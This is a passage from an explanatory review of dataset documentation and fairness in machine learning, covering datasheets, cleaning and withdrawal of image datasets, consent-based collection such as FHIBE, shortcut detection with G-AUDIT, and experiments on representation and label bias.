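Ten of the 11 people with a datasheet read at least part of it, including all seven who raised a problem unprompted. Four of those seven raised the problem while reading the datasheet. One participant read the whole datasheet but jokingly dismissed much of it with remarks such as "don't care". The same participant said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reaching the question about the dataset's impact on the people in it.

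This suggests that datasheets help people notice problems, but the experiment was too small to be sure. If the datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still produce a difference at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. Boyd points out that people who said nothing may have noticed a problem and thought it irrelevant to the task. All 12 participants without a datasheet identified at least one problem by the end of the interview, so a manager who asked about ethics might have had much the same effect.

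The evidence that readers act on what they notice is weaker. Participants made few decisions during the session. The four who suggested replacing the dataset all had a datasheet, but one participant without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Those who wanted to correct the imbalance disagreed about what the right balance was. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, while others wanted to match the shops' customers or the US population. One planned to darken photographs of light-skinned people.

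The experiment's conditions were also unusually favourable. Boyd's datasheet was detailed and explicit about the imbalance, unlike most of the cards on Hugging Face. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were prominent in the news. The participants had no deadline and no manager who wanted the product finished.

Working in groups may help people reach a decision. Winecoff and Bogen describe a 2022 study in which Wikipedia communities used a documentation toolkit to discuss what different people wanted from a model and which trade-offs to accept. Participants made better-informed decisions about the model's design. But the toolkit combined documentation with organized discussion, so the benefit may have come mainly from the discussion.

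### Criticisms and replies

Critics mainly complain that documentation is usually voluntary, that nobody checks it, and that people often write it after finishing the dataset.

Documentation written late is a problem because people forget what they did. Gebru and colleagues unintentionally illustrated this when they wrote a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007. They chose it largely because its creators had documented it so well, but they still had to answer "unknown" to the question about ethical review. The creators had not published a breakdown by race and sex, so Gebru and colleagues took the figures from a paper other researchers wrote after developers had already been using the dataset for years. It found that 77.5% of the people were men and 83.5% were white.

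Winecoff and Bogen cite research that found incorrect licence information in some public documentation. Most surveys would not detect such errors. Hutiri and colleagues, for instance, recorded when a dataset's makers mentioned consent but did not confirm that anyone had consented.

One response to the lack of incentives is to make documentation easier by having AI extract it from research papers. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the whole paper at once, did best. All the systems had the most difficulty with the longer "responsible AI" fields, where the relevant facts may be scattered across a paper.

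Newer models may extract facts more reliably, but no model can extract a fact that the makers never wrote down. Gebru and colleagues also did not want software to fill in datasheets, because the makers would then skip the reflection that datasheets were meant to prompt. Automation therefore seems more useful for helping readers find information than for improving the makers' decisions. It could also give people more time for questions that software can't answer, such as why they chose a particular label.

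*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a complete datasheet describes a dataset without measuring its quality. It proposes a scoring guide with ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the people who labelled it and the checks on their work. Human reviewers or language models can apply the guide, and the researchers tried it on 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Standard scores would make datasets easier to compare. But a reviewer who scores a dataset from its paper still depends on the authors' account, and a carefully checked dataset may have the wrong label for a particular use.

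Conferences can also make documentation compulsory. NeurIPS encouraged datasheets when it opened a track for datasets in 2021, required Croissant files in 2025 and added the "responsible AI" fields to the requirement in 2026. Winata and colleagues reported in 2025 that ICML and ICLR, two other leading machine learning conferences, required no datasheet or checklist for datasets. The main computer vision conferences, where many researchers present face datasets, did not appear to promote them either. Winata and colleagues also found that conferences enforced existing rules unevenly, and that authors gave vague answers that reviewers had little time to examine.

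A conference can reject a paper, which gives researchers a strong reason to comply with its documentation requirements, but it has no such power over a bank or hospital that trains a model on its own records and publishes nothing. Some laws now require documentation from such organizations.

### Whether documentation reduces harm

None of these studies measured whether documenting a dataset led to fewer people being harmed by a working product built with it. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that limited evidence directly links documentation even to better governance, meaning how organizations manage the risks of their systems.

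A large company could run a much better test. It could require datasheets for a randomly chosen half of its new datasets, have auditors examine both halves without knowing which was which, and compare the finished products' error rates by group. It would also need to record which datasets the teams rejected, since there is no product to audit if a team abandons a project because of a datasheet. To measure harm, the company would have to find out how the remaining errors affected people, such as how many customers lost access to their accounts and for how long.

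## Collecting, cleaning and withdrawing datasets

A datasheet can describe a dataset's faults, but it doesn't fix them. Since 2019, makers of large image datasets have responded to such faults by deleting the worst parts, withdrawing whole datasets or collecting new ones.

### Cleaning ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that helped start the current era of AI. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They used search engines to find pictures for each noun, then had online workers confirm that the pictures matched. WordNet includes slurs, and the creators' first attempt to screen them out in 2009 missed many. ImageNet therefore contained photographs of real people labelled with slurs.

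In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed all 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet, which some of them had built. First, 12 graduate students flagged every category that was offensive in itself or that, like a religion or a sexual orientation, could offend if misapplied. Online workers then rated how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Rock star" averaged 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The researchers recommended against training image-recognition models on categories that scored below 4.

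| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All categories of people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Inoffensive but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

The second test matters because a photograph can't usually show that someone is Bahamian. An image search for Bahamians returns the most distinctive pictures, such as people in traditional costume, and a model trained on them learns a stereotype. Checking the pictures one at a time would not reveal this, since each may well show a Bahamian. The ratings were an imperfect guide, however, as workers gave "daughter" a 5 although nothing visible distinguishes daughters from other women and girls.

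Yang and colleagues also examined who appeared in the remaining categories. Women were under-represented overall. On average, only 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin, but for "rapper" the figure was 66.4%.

They decided not to publish these labels, because a wrong guess about a person's gender or skin colour could distress that person. Instead they proposed a website that would balance a category by leaving pictures out. In an invented example, "programmer" has 180 pictures of men and 20 of women. A user who asked for equal numbers would get 18 of each and lose the other 164. The site would withhold a tenth of the smaller group to make it harder to work out the gender label of any missing picture. Balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few pictures, so the site would handle one trait at a time. Without the labels, outside researchers could not use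 the pictures to compare a model's error rates between groups.

The paper described the deletions and the website as plans. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) confirms that the images in the offensive categories were later removed from ImageNet. The effect on most models was probably small, because most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories, and the only three in it that describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) passed both tests.

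People also appear in photographs labelled with other nouns. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found voyeuristic beach photographs in the popular subset, under labels such as "bikini". With a reverse image search, they could easily identify people in the pictures, most of them women, including teachers and doctors.

### Withdrawn datasets and their copies

Prabhu and Birhane also examined Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures that researchers at MIT had collected using WordNet's nouns. Some of its categories were named with racist or misogynistic slurs. After the press reported this in 2020, the creators withdrew the whole dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their reason for not deleting only the offensive categories, which was that there were too many pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, for people to check by eye. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,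 two popular benchmarks drawn from Tiny Images, stayed in use.

To find out what withdrawal achieves, Peng and colleagues studied two other datasets that their creators took down in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, had about 10 million photographs of supposed celebrities, many of them fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC was video of people walking around Duke University's campus. Companies linked to mass surveillance had used both datasets, and the people in them had not consented.

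The researchers read a fifth of the papers that cited these datasets or others derived from them. Among papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which implies hundreds in total. All but one of the DukeMTMC uses involved a derived dataset, usually a set of cropped images of pedestrians. Anyone could still download all of MS-Celeb-1M from third-party sites, and 20 public code repositories offered models trained on it. Some of the 2020 papers may describe work that began before the withdrawals, but the count leaves out all use by companies that published nothing.

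Part of the problem was that neither withdrawal came with a clear official request to stop using the data. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized for breaking the university's rules on research ethics, but not through an official channel. Removing the websites also removed the licences, including one that had banned people from passing on copies. Peng and colleagues want creators to announce withdrawals prominently wherever copies remain, and conferences to make authors check whether their datasets have been withdrawn. They acknowledge that withdrawal also has a drawback, because researchers need access to a dataset to study the systems trained on it.

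LAION-5B, a much larger dataset released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, lists links to more than 5 billion web images along with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material, including more than 1,000 images that outside experts had confirmed. LAION took the dataset down and, in August 2024, released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. It also published the information others needed to remove the same links from their own copies, which partly addresses the problem that Peng and colleagues identified.

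However, matching images against a list finds only those that somebody has already reported, and it does not address captions that demean a group. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION datasets of 400 million and 2 billion captioned images and found that hateful text was nearly 12% more common in the larger one.

### Filters that remove more of some groups

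Nobody can read billions of captions or web pages, so developers rely on automatic filters, which can themselves introduce bias. Google's C4, a large collection of English web text for training language models, left out every page containing any word from a list of about 400 "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reconstructed what the filter had removed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Only about 31% of the excluded pages they sampled fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

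The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in white American English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, though many were neither sexual nor offensive. The researchers advised against using word lists this way. The exact dialect figures are uncertain because the dialect labels came from a program developed on tweets. If that program associated swearing with African American English, it would have exaggerated the gap.

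Developers of image datasets often filter them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, and keep the pairs with the highest scores. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Agnew and colleagues tested this method on CommonPool, a public collection of images and captions from the web. The filter was more likely to exclude data that appeared to concern LGBTQ+ people, older women or younger men. Some of these groups were already scarce in the collection, so filtering made their under-representation worse. A separate filter for sexual content let explicit images through.

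These filters remove a lot of spam and pornography, and a dataset without a filter could harm the same groups in other ways. But a developer who reports only how much a filter removed can't tell whether it made the data less representative. To find out, the developer has to compare removal rates between groups, as an audit compares error rates.

### More diverse faces at the expense of privacy

Gender Shades gave technology companies a strong reason to collect more photographs of people with darker skin. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of each face, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. IBM said people could opt out, but NBC News reported two months after the release that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use and that removing a photograph was almost impossible.

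The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a work. Prabhu and Birhane point out that such a licence covers only the copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer. It doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed to anything, and it doesn't protect that person's identity. MegaFace, another face dataset, came from the same kind of source. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) cites a New York Times investigation which found that people in MegaFace could easily be identified from the Flickr account details attached to their photographs. The creators of both datasets have since deleted them.

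Asking people directly does not guarantee meaningful consent either. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Google wanted its new phone's face-unlock feature to work for a wide range of people. Some of the contractors said managers had told them to describe the scan as a game and to hide that they were recording faces. Google suspended the project.

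In both cases the company tried to correct under-representation, but it exposed the under-represented people to a new risk by storing their faces in someone else's database. Without the scans, they might have had trouble unlocking a phone, but they would have avoided that risk.

### Collecting photographs with consent

Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese electronics company, set out to build a diverse dataset without these faults. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries or areas. Of 27 earlier datasets that researchers had used to test fairness, only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

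Participants signed consent forms and sent in photographs of themselves through data companies. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a picture. The data companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that. Sony used an AI image editor to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates. It also recorded disability and pregnancy, if people chose to disclose them, but published only the totals.

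Participants in Sony's image dataset can withdraw and keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that Sony then removes the person's pictures, publishes a new version and asks every user by email to delete the old one. Sony keeps a record of who has downloaded the dataset so that it can contact them. It can't undo anything that others made from the pictures before the withdrawal, and participants had to accept this when they signed.

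The licence lets companies and researchers test systems on FHIBE but not train them on it, except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias. It also bans uses such as evaluating police software. The restriction follows from what participants consented to, a project for making AI fairer. Limiting training also makes withdrawal more meaningful, because deleting a photograph from a test set largely ends its use, whereas a model trained on that photograph would keep whatever it had learned. It also helps keep tests reliable, because a model's results on images it was trained on are not a fair measure of its performance.

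Xiang and colleagues used the dataset to test many existing models. Results tended to be best for younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst for older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry, though the pattern varied between models. The detailed labels helped explain some gaps. Face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the researchers traced this to greater variation in those people's hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, instead of collecting more faces from a particular group.

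The choice of test set can also reverse a finding. Models that detect people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but on people with lighter skin in FACET, a dataset from Meta. For one model, the difference by skin tone was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at FHIBE photographs in which most of the body was visible. Pose and obstructions may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the datasets, although a smaller sample also makes any real difference harder to detect.

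Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and published just over a third of them, so each one it published cost about $30. Checking, legal work and a data platform added roughly $450,000, and 25 staff worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. At $30 each, a dataset of 14 million photographs, the size of ImageNet, would cost more than $400 million. A larger project would probably pay less per photograph, but Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a way to collect data like this at the scale training requires.

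Good pay also attracted fraud. The data companies offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched online for pictures of 400 randomly chosen people from those who remained, and removed the 14 people it found. If that rate of 3.5% applies to everyone else, dozens of people in the published dataset may not have consented. The suspicious images more often showed people who were older or had lighter skin, so removing them made the dataset less balanced.

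FHIBE has other gaps. Africa supplied 44.7% of the photographs and Europe only 4.4%. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including Illinois and Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data. The pictures are less varied than those from the web, with people usually close to the camera and in the centre. Many models scored higher on them than on older test sets, and a model that does well on FHIBE could still perform poorly on pictures of crowded streets.

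### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

A dataset balanced by age, sex and skin tone can still contain misleading patterns, which researchers call shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics, one of which specializes in cancer. Doctors at the cancer clinic often place a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth. A model can learn that rulers, or the clinic's better camera, indicate cancer, and then make mistakes on photographs from a patient who has only a smartphone.

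Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool that searches for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It calculates two numbers for every attribute recorded about the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*).

The first number, utility, measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

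utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. In a hypothetical dataset, half the lesions are malignant, and a ruler appears beside 90% of the malignant ones and 10% of the benign ones. Knowing whether a ruler is present reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, to 0.47, so the utility is 0.53. If rulers were equally common beside both kinds of lesion, the utility would be zero. The tool also adjusts these figures for chance.

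A useful attribute is dangerous only if a model can detect it. The second number, detectability, comes from training a separate model to predict the attribute from the image and measuring how much its predictions reveal about the true value. That model might predict that an image came from the cancer clinic only because it detected a cancer. Where a disease affects how an image looks, the researchers therefore train separate predictors on malignant and benign lesions.

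They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top have nothing to do with the patient and are probably proxies for the clinic or its camera. Resizing every image to the same dimensions did not hide them, because the predictor could still recover the original height from other traces in the picture.

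To estimate how much damage such a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the training images that was about as informative as these attributes. They then tested the model on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. The model's AUC fell by about 0.2. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This large drop is a worst case, because a real clinic would rarely reverse a pattern completely and real shortcuts are harder to detect than the artificial mark.

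One dataset contains 5,201 excerpts from medical notes, labelled for language that stigmatizes patients. In two of three tasks, the doctor's specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still produce unequal results by race or sex, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

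An expert has to decide whether an attribute the tool flags is a shortcut or a legitimate clue, as age may be for skin cancer. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) showed with hundreds of trained models that an earlier version of the tool could reliably find nearly invisible marks planted in images. That is good evidence for the method, but the method works only on recorded attributes. If nobody noted which photographs contained a ruler, the tool could not test for rulers directly.

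The tool also misses under-representation and label bias. The score of 0.000 for skin colour means only that skin colour was almost no help in predicting which lesions were labelled malignant. A dataset with hardly any dark-skinned patients could get the same score. And because the tool treats every label as correct, it would not detect the bias if doctors had missed more cancers in one group than in another.

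## Experiments that change the training data

Balancing a dataset or correcting its labels is worthwhile only if models trained on the changed data make fewer errors about the people for whom earlier models worked badly. To test this, researchers train the same kind of model on two versions of a dataset that differ in one respect, such as the share of women, and compare the models' errors.

### Three sources of a gap

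In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divided each group's error rate into three parts. The three parts are easier to understand with the example of a hospital that trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of patients.

- Variance is the error that comes from the luck of the sample. If some of the models would flag a patient and others would not, the result depends on which sample the hospital happened to use.
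- Model bias is the error that remains when most of the models agree on a worse prediction than the features allow. The formula is usually too simple, such as a straight line where the risk rises and then falls with age. ("Bias" has its statistical meaning here and does not imply prejudice.)
- Noise is the error that even the best possible formula would make, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

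The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts, as in this invented example.

| Contribution to the error rate | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Model bias | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Variance | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Total | 15% | 25% | 10 points |

More examples reduce variance, because each unusual patient then has less influence on the formula and models trained on different samples become more alike. Chen and colleagues found that error rates fitted a simple curve:

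error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples, α and β determine how much of the error more data can remove and how quickly, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose β is 0.5 and the hospital collects four times as many examples from group B. The group's variance halves to 4.5 points, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5.5. With unlimited data on both groups, the variance would vanish, but the four-point gap due to noise would remain.

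Reducing noise takes better measurements, such as a blood test that distinguishes patients whose records now look the same. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal error rates only if it gets new information or makes more avoidable errors about one group (levelling down).

Researchers usually don't know the best possible formula, so they often can't measure noise or model bias directly, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. But they can enlarge a training set step by step and measure how the gap in error rates between groups changes. Chen and colleagues did this with census data on 32,561 Americans, training models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%.

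With most of the dataset in use, the gaps were about six percentage points in false negative rates and eight in false positive rates. The fitted curves implied that unlimited data of the same kind would narrow the first gap to about four points and leave the second at about eight.

The researchers then looked for groups in which the features might be less informative about women. Among managers and executives who earned more than $50,000, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. Among people in other occupations who earned that much, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggested dividing the "managerial" category into more specific jobs, but they did not collect the data to test this.

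A group's size did not reliably predict how accurate a model was for that group. The researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 71% of the data, but error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. In a third dataset of book reviews, ratings were harder to predict for female authors, and the curves suggested that adding reviews of the less represented gender could close the gap completely. This was a projection, and all three analyses assumed the labels were correct.

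### Changing who is in the data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) kept the number of training images constant and varied the proportion that came from women, whereas the census experiment added people of every kind. The researchers trained neural networks to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays from NIH ChestX-ray14, a public collection. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and each disease was equally common among the men and the women. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

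Models trained only on X-rays of one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex was significantly worse than with an equal split. Models trained on equal numbers of men and women showed no detectable loss on either sex compared with models trained on that sex alone. The pattern held with two other types of network and a second X-ray collection. This is strong evidence that representation can affect performance, although a statistically significant drop may be small.

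The gaps can be much larger in dermatology. Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, assembled 440 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, almost all from people with the lightest or darkest skin types. They matched the two groups as closely as they could by diagnosis, age and sex. Biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis. One existing model, trained mostly on white patients, detected 69% of the cancers in light skin but 23% of those in dark skin.

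The team first tried to narrow the gap without new data, using three training methods designed to make a model work well for every group. None made a significant difference. The test was not ideal, because the old training images had no record of skin tone and the researchers had to use each image's source as a rough substitute.

Adding data worked better. For the final version of the study, published in 2022 with 656 photographs, the team fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on some of the new images. Daneshjou said this closed the gap in performance (Medical Xpress, 2022). However, the new training images came from the same collection as the test images, so the improvement might be smaller at other clinics.

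Training on equal numbers of images does not guarantee equal performance across skin tones. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (Aggarwal, 2021) compared a model trained on lighter skin with one trained on the same number of images of darker skin. According to a later review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), each set had 150 images, and the lighter-skin model was still better at telling two kinds of skin cancer apart. The images of darker skin may have contained more noise, or they may have varied more, in which case a model would need more of them to do equally well. It is hard to tell which from only 150 images in each set. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a meta-analysis, still found a gap, and estimated that the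 AUC of such systems was 0.07 lower for darker skin.

### Cues that balancing leaves behind

Some datasets have many pictures of women but show them doing different things from men. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied two such datasets: imSitu, which labels activities such as cooking, and COCO, which labels everyday objects. They removed pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with every label, then trained models to predict the labels.

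To see whether the models still relied on gender, the researchers trained a second program to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman, first from the picture's true labels and then from the model's outputs. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Correct guesses from the true labels | Correct guesses from the model's outputs |
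|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 68% | 77% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54% | 75% |
| COCO, original | 68% | 70% |
| COCO, balanced | 53% | 63% |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but much less from the outputs. Wang and colleagues think the models picked up cues nobody had labelled. For example, a dataset might show men and women cooking equally often, but children might often appear in cooking scenes and appear more often with women than with men. A model can learn to associate children with cooking, and will then predict cooking too often for women. The researchers could not balance the number of children because the dataset had no label for them.

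The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the guessing program received detailed scores for the model's outputs but only yes-or-no values for the labels. Original and balanced data can still be compared within each column. A more serious limitation is that outputs can reveal gender without being less accurate for women. The balanced COCO set also had only about a quarter of the original images, and the model trained on it was less accurate. Changing the training method to penalize the model for retaining information about gender was more effective than balancing the data.

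Balancing had a larger effect in a much bigger experiment. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP-style models, each on a billion captioned pictures. They balanced the data by discarding about 10% of it, and measured two kinds of bias.

The first was a tendency to choose the word "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no evidence of either. Balancing the data reduced this, even when only the last tenth of training used balanced data. The second, an association between gender and occupation, was more persistent. It weakened gradually as balanced data made up more of the training, so a short period of balanced data at the end had little effect.

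The researchers also tested a newer type of model by showing it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asking which person had a certain job, such as nurse. For the job with the most uneven results, the gap between how often the model chose each gender fell from 39 percentage points to 30 on one set of faces, meaning that it went from picking one gender about 69% of the time to about 65%. The gap fell from 38 points to 34 on a second set of faces, and from 28 to 21 on more varied pictures.

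The researchers also tried breaking the link between gender and proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the general preference for "man" but made the occupational associations worse, probably because the balancing program could not satisfy so many requirements at once. They concluded that balancing helps but is "insufficient" by itself.

### Missing people and wrong labels

None of these experiments tested the effect of unfair labels. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared that problem directly with under-representation. They altered the training data of seven datasets in two ways. In some versions they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but flipped some of its positive labels to negative, so that the data might record a sick woman as healthy. They left the test data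 unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table gives the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for four of their eight comparisons. A larger number means the model did worse at finding true positives in the disadvantaged group.

| Task and groups | Original data | Whole group removed | A fifth of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
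| Chest disease, women and men | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, women and men | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin tumours, dark and light skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, other races and white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, the first two in the table. For income, removing 80% of the women made almost no difference. Flipping all the positive labels significantly widened the gap in six of the eight. That test is extreme, because no real dataset would record every sick woman as healthy. But in the X-ray data, mislabelling just a fifth of the positive cases among women widened the gap more than removing all the women did.

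Proxies explain much of the variation between datasets. A program could tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), but was much worse at inferring race from the employment data (0.68). A model that can recognize women learns to apply the false labels only to them, but if it can't tell the groups apart, it spreads the errors across both. This happened in the employment data, where the true positive rate fell for white people too, so the small gap in the last row does not mean that the false labels did little damage. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from the income data, false labels had less effect on the gap.

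They also reported that, once a fifth of a group's positive labels are false, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but only one of those six differences was larger than its standard deviation. These results are a good reason to check labels before adding people to a dataset, but they are weak evidence for excluding anyone. The researchers warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion.

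These findings conflict less with the earlier studies than they seem to. Ceccon and colleagues used the same X-ray collection as Larrazabal and colleagues, and both teams found that leaving women out made models worse for women, though the newer experiment showed that the resulting gap was modest. People with the darkest skin made up only 14% of the skin data to begin with, so removing them shows the effect of going from few examples to none, whereas Daneshjou and colleagues tested the effect of adding more.

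The type of model also matters. The figures for income and employment come from logistic regression, a simple formula that has little variance and so needs relatively few examples. Removing women from the income data did more harm to random forests, which are more flexible. Their gap in accuracy averaged over positive and negative cases widened by ten points, compared with six for logistic regression. Chen and colleagues' account of variance would predict this difference.

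### Matching the remedy to the fault

Whether more data will help therefore depends on what is wrong with the data already collected.

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | More examples from that group | Good: Larrazabal and colleagues changed only the mix of men and women |
| Features that reveal less about one group | Better measurements | Mainly theoretical: Chen and colleagues proposed new features but did not collect them |
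| Unwanted associations with a group | Balanced data from the start of training, plus a change in the training method | Mixed: balancing did little for Wang and colleagues and more for Alabdulmohsin and colleagues |
| Labels that are wrong for one group | New labels from a better source | Good evidence of the damage from Ceccon and colleagues, but less evidence about repairs |

If a dataset has both wrong labels and strong proxies, developers should correct the labels first. Removing proxies can narrow the gap between groups, but the model still learns from false labels and may just make errors about everyone. Ceccon and colleagues added false labels to datasets, which shows how much harm such labels can do but not how well a developer could find and correct the false labels that occur in real data. The best evidence that correction can work is still the health-care risk score, where a new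 label removed most of the measured bias.

A developer can test for variance without collecting more data by training on half the existing data and then on all of it. If the gap between groups narrows, more data of the same kind will probably help. If it does not, the cause may be the features, the type of model or the labels.

*Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies that tried to make models fairer by changing their data. Thirty-five modified existing datasets, for example by deleting or duplicating examples, and only six dealt with acquiring new data. None combined the two. Twenty-three studies removed poor examples or reduced their influence, while 13 tried to improve labels and one considered acquiring new labels. Deck and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer to modify existing data because collecting new data costs more and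 the benefits are hard to predict.

The review surveys the methods but does not compare how well they work. Its search also missed relevant experiments, including those by Larrazabal and colleagues on chest X-rays and by Wang and colleagues on balanced image sets. The share of studies that test a change in representation may therefore be higher than the review reports.

### Faults shared by training and test data

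Most of these experiments measured the gap on a random portion of the dataset that the training examples came from. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) describes this as common practice and warns that models which score well on such tests can perform poorly elsewhere. Any fault in the original dataset is likely to be in both the training and test portions. Ceccon and colleagues, for instance, added no errors to their X-ray test set, but its labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. If radiologists had missed a disease more often in women, the test would have counted those misses as correct.

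A faulty test can make a successful repair look like a failure. If the test records list some sick women as healthy and the retrained model correctly identifies them as sick, those correct results count as false positives. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers with little reliable data about a disadvantaged group use it for testing before they use any for training.

Testing on data from a different source can expose faults that the original test set shares with the training data. The skin model that missed most cancers in dark skin had an AUC of 0.88 on its own test images but only 0.53 on the Stanford photographs, which is barely better than guessing. Some of that drop occurred because doctors tend to biopsy ambiguous lesions, which are harder for a model to classify. That is less likely to explain the difference between light and dark skin, since Daneshjou and colleagues matched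 the lesions by diagnosis.

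## Experiments that compare fairness algorithms

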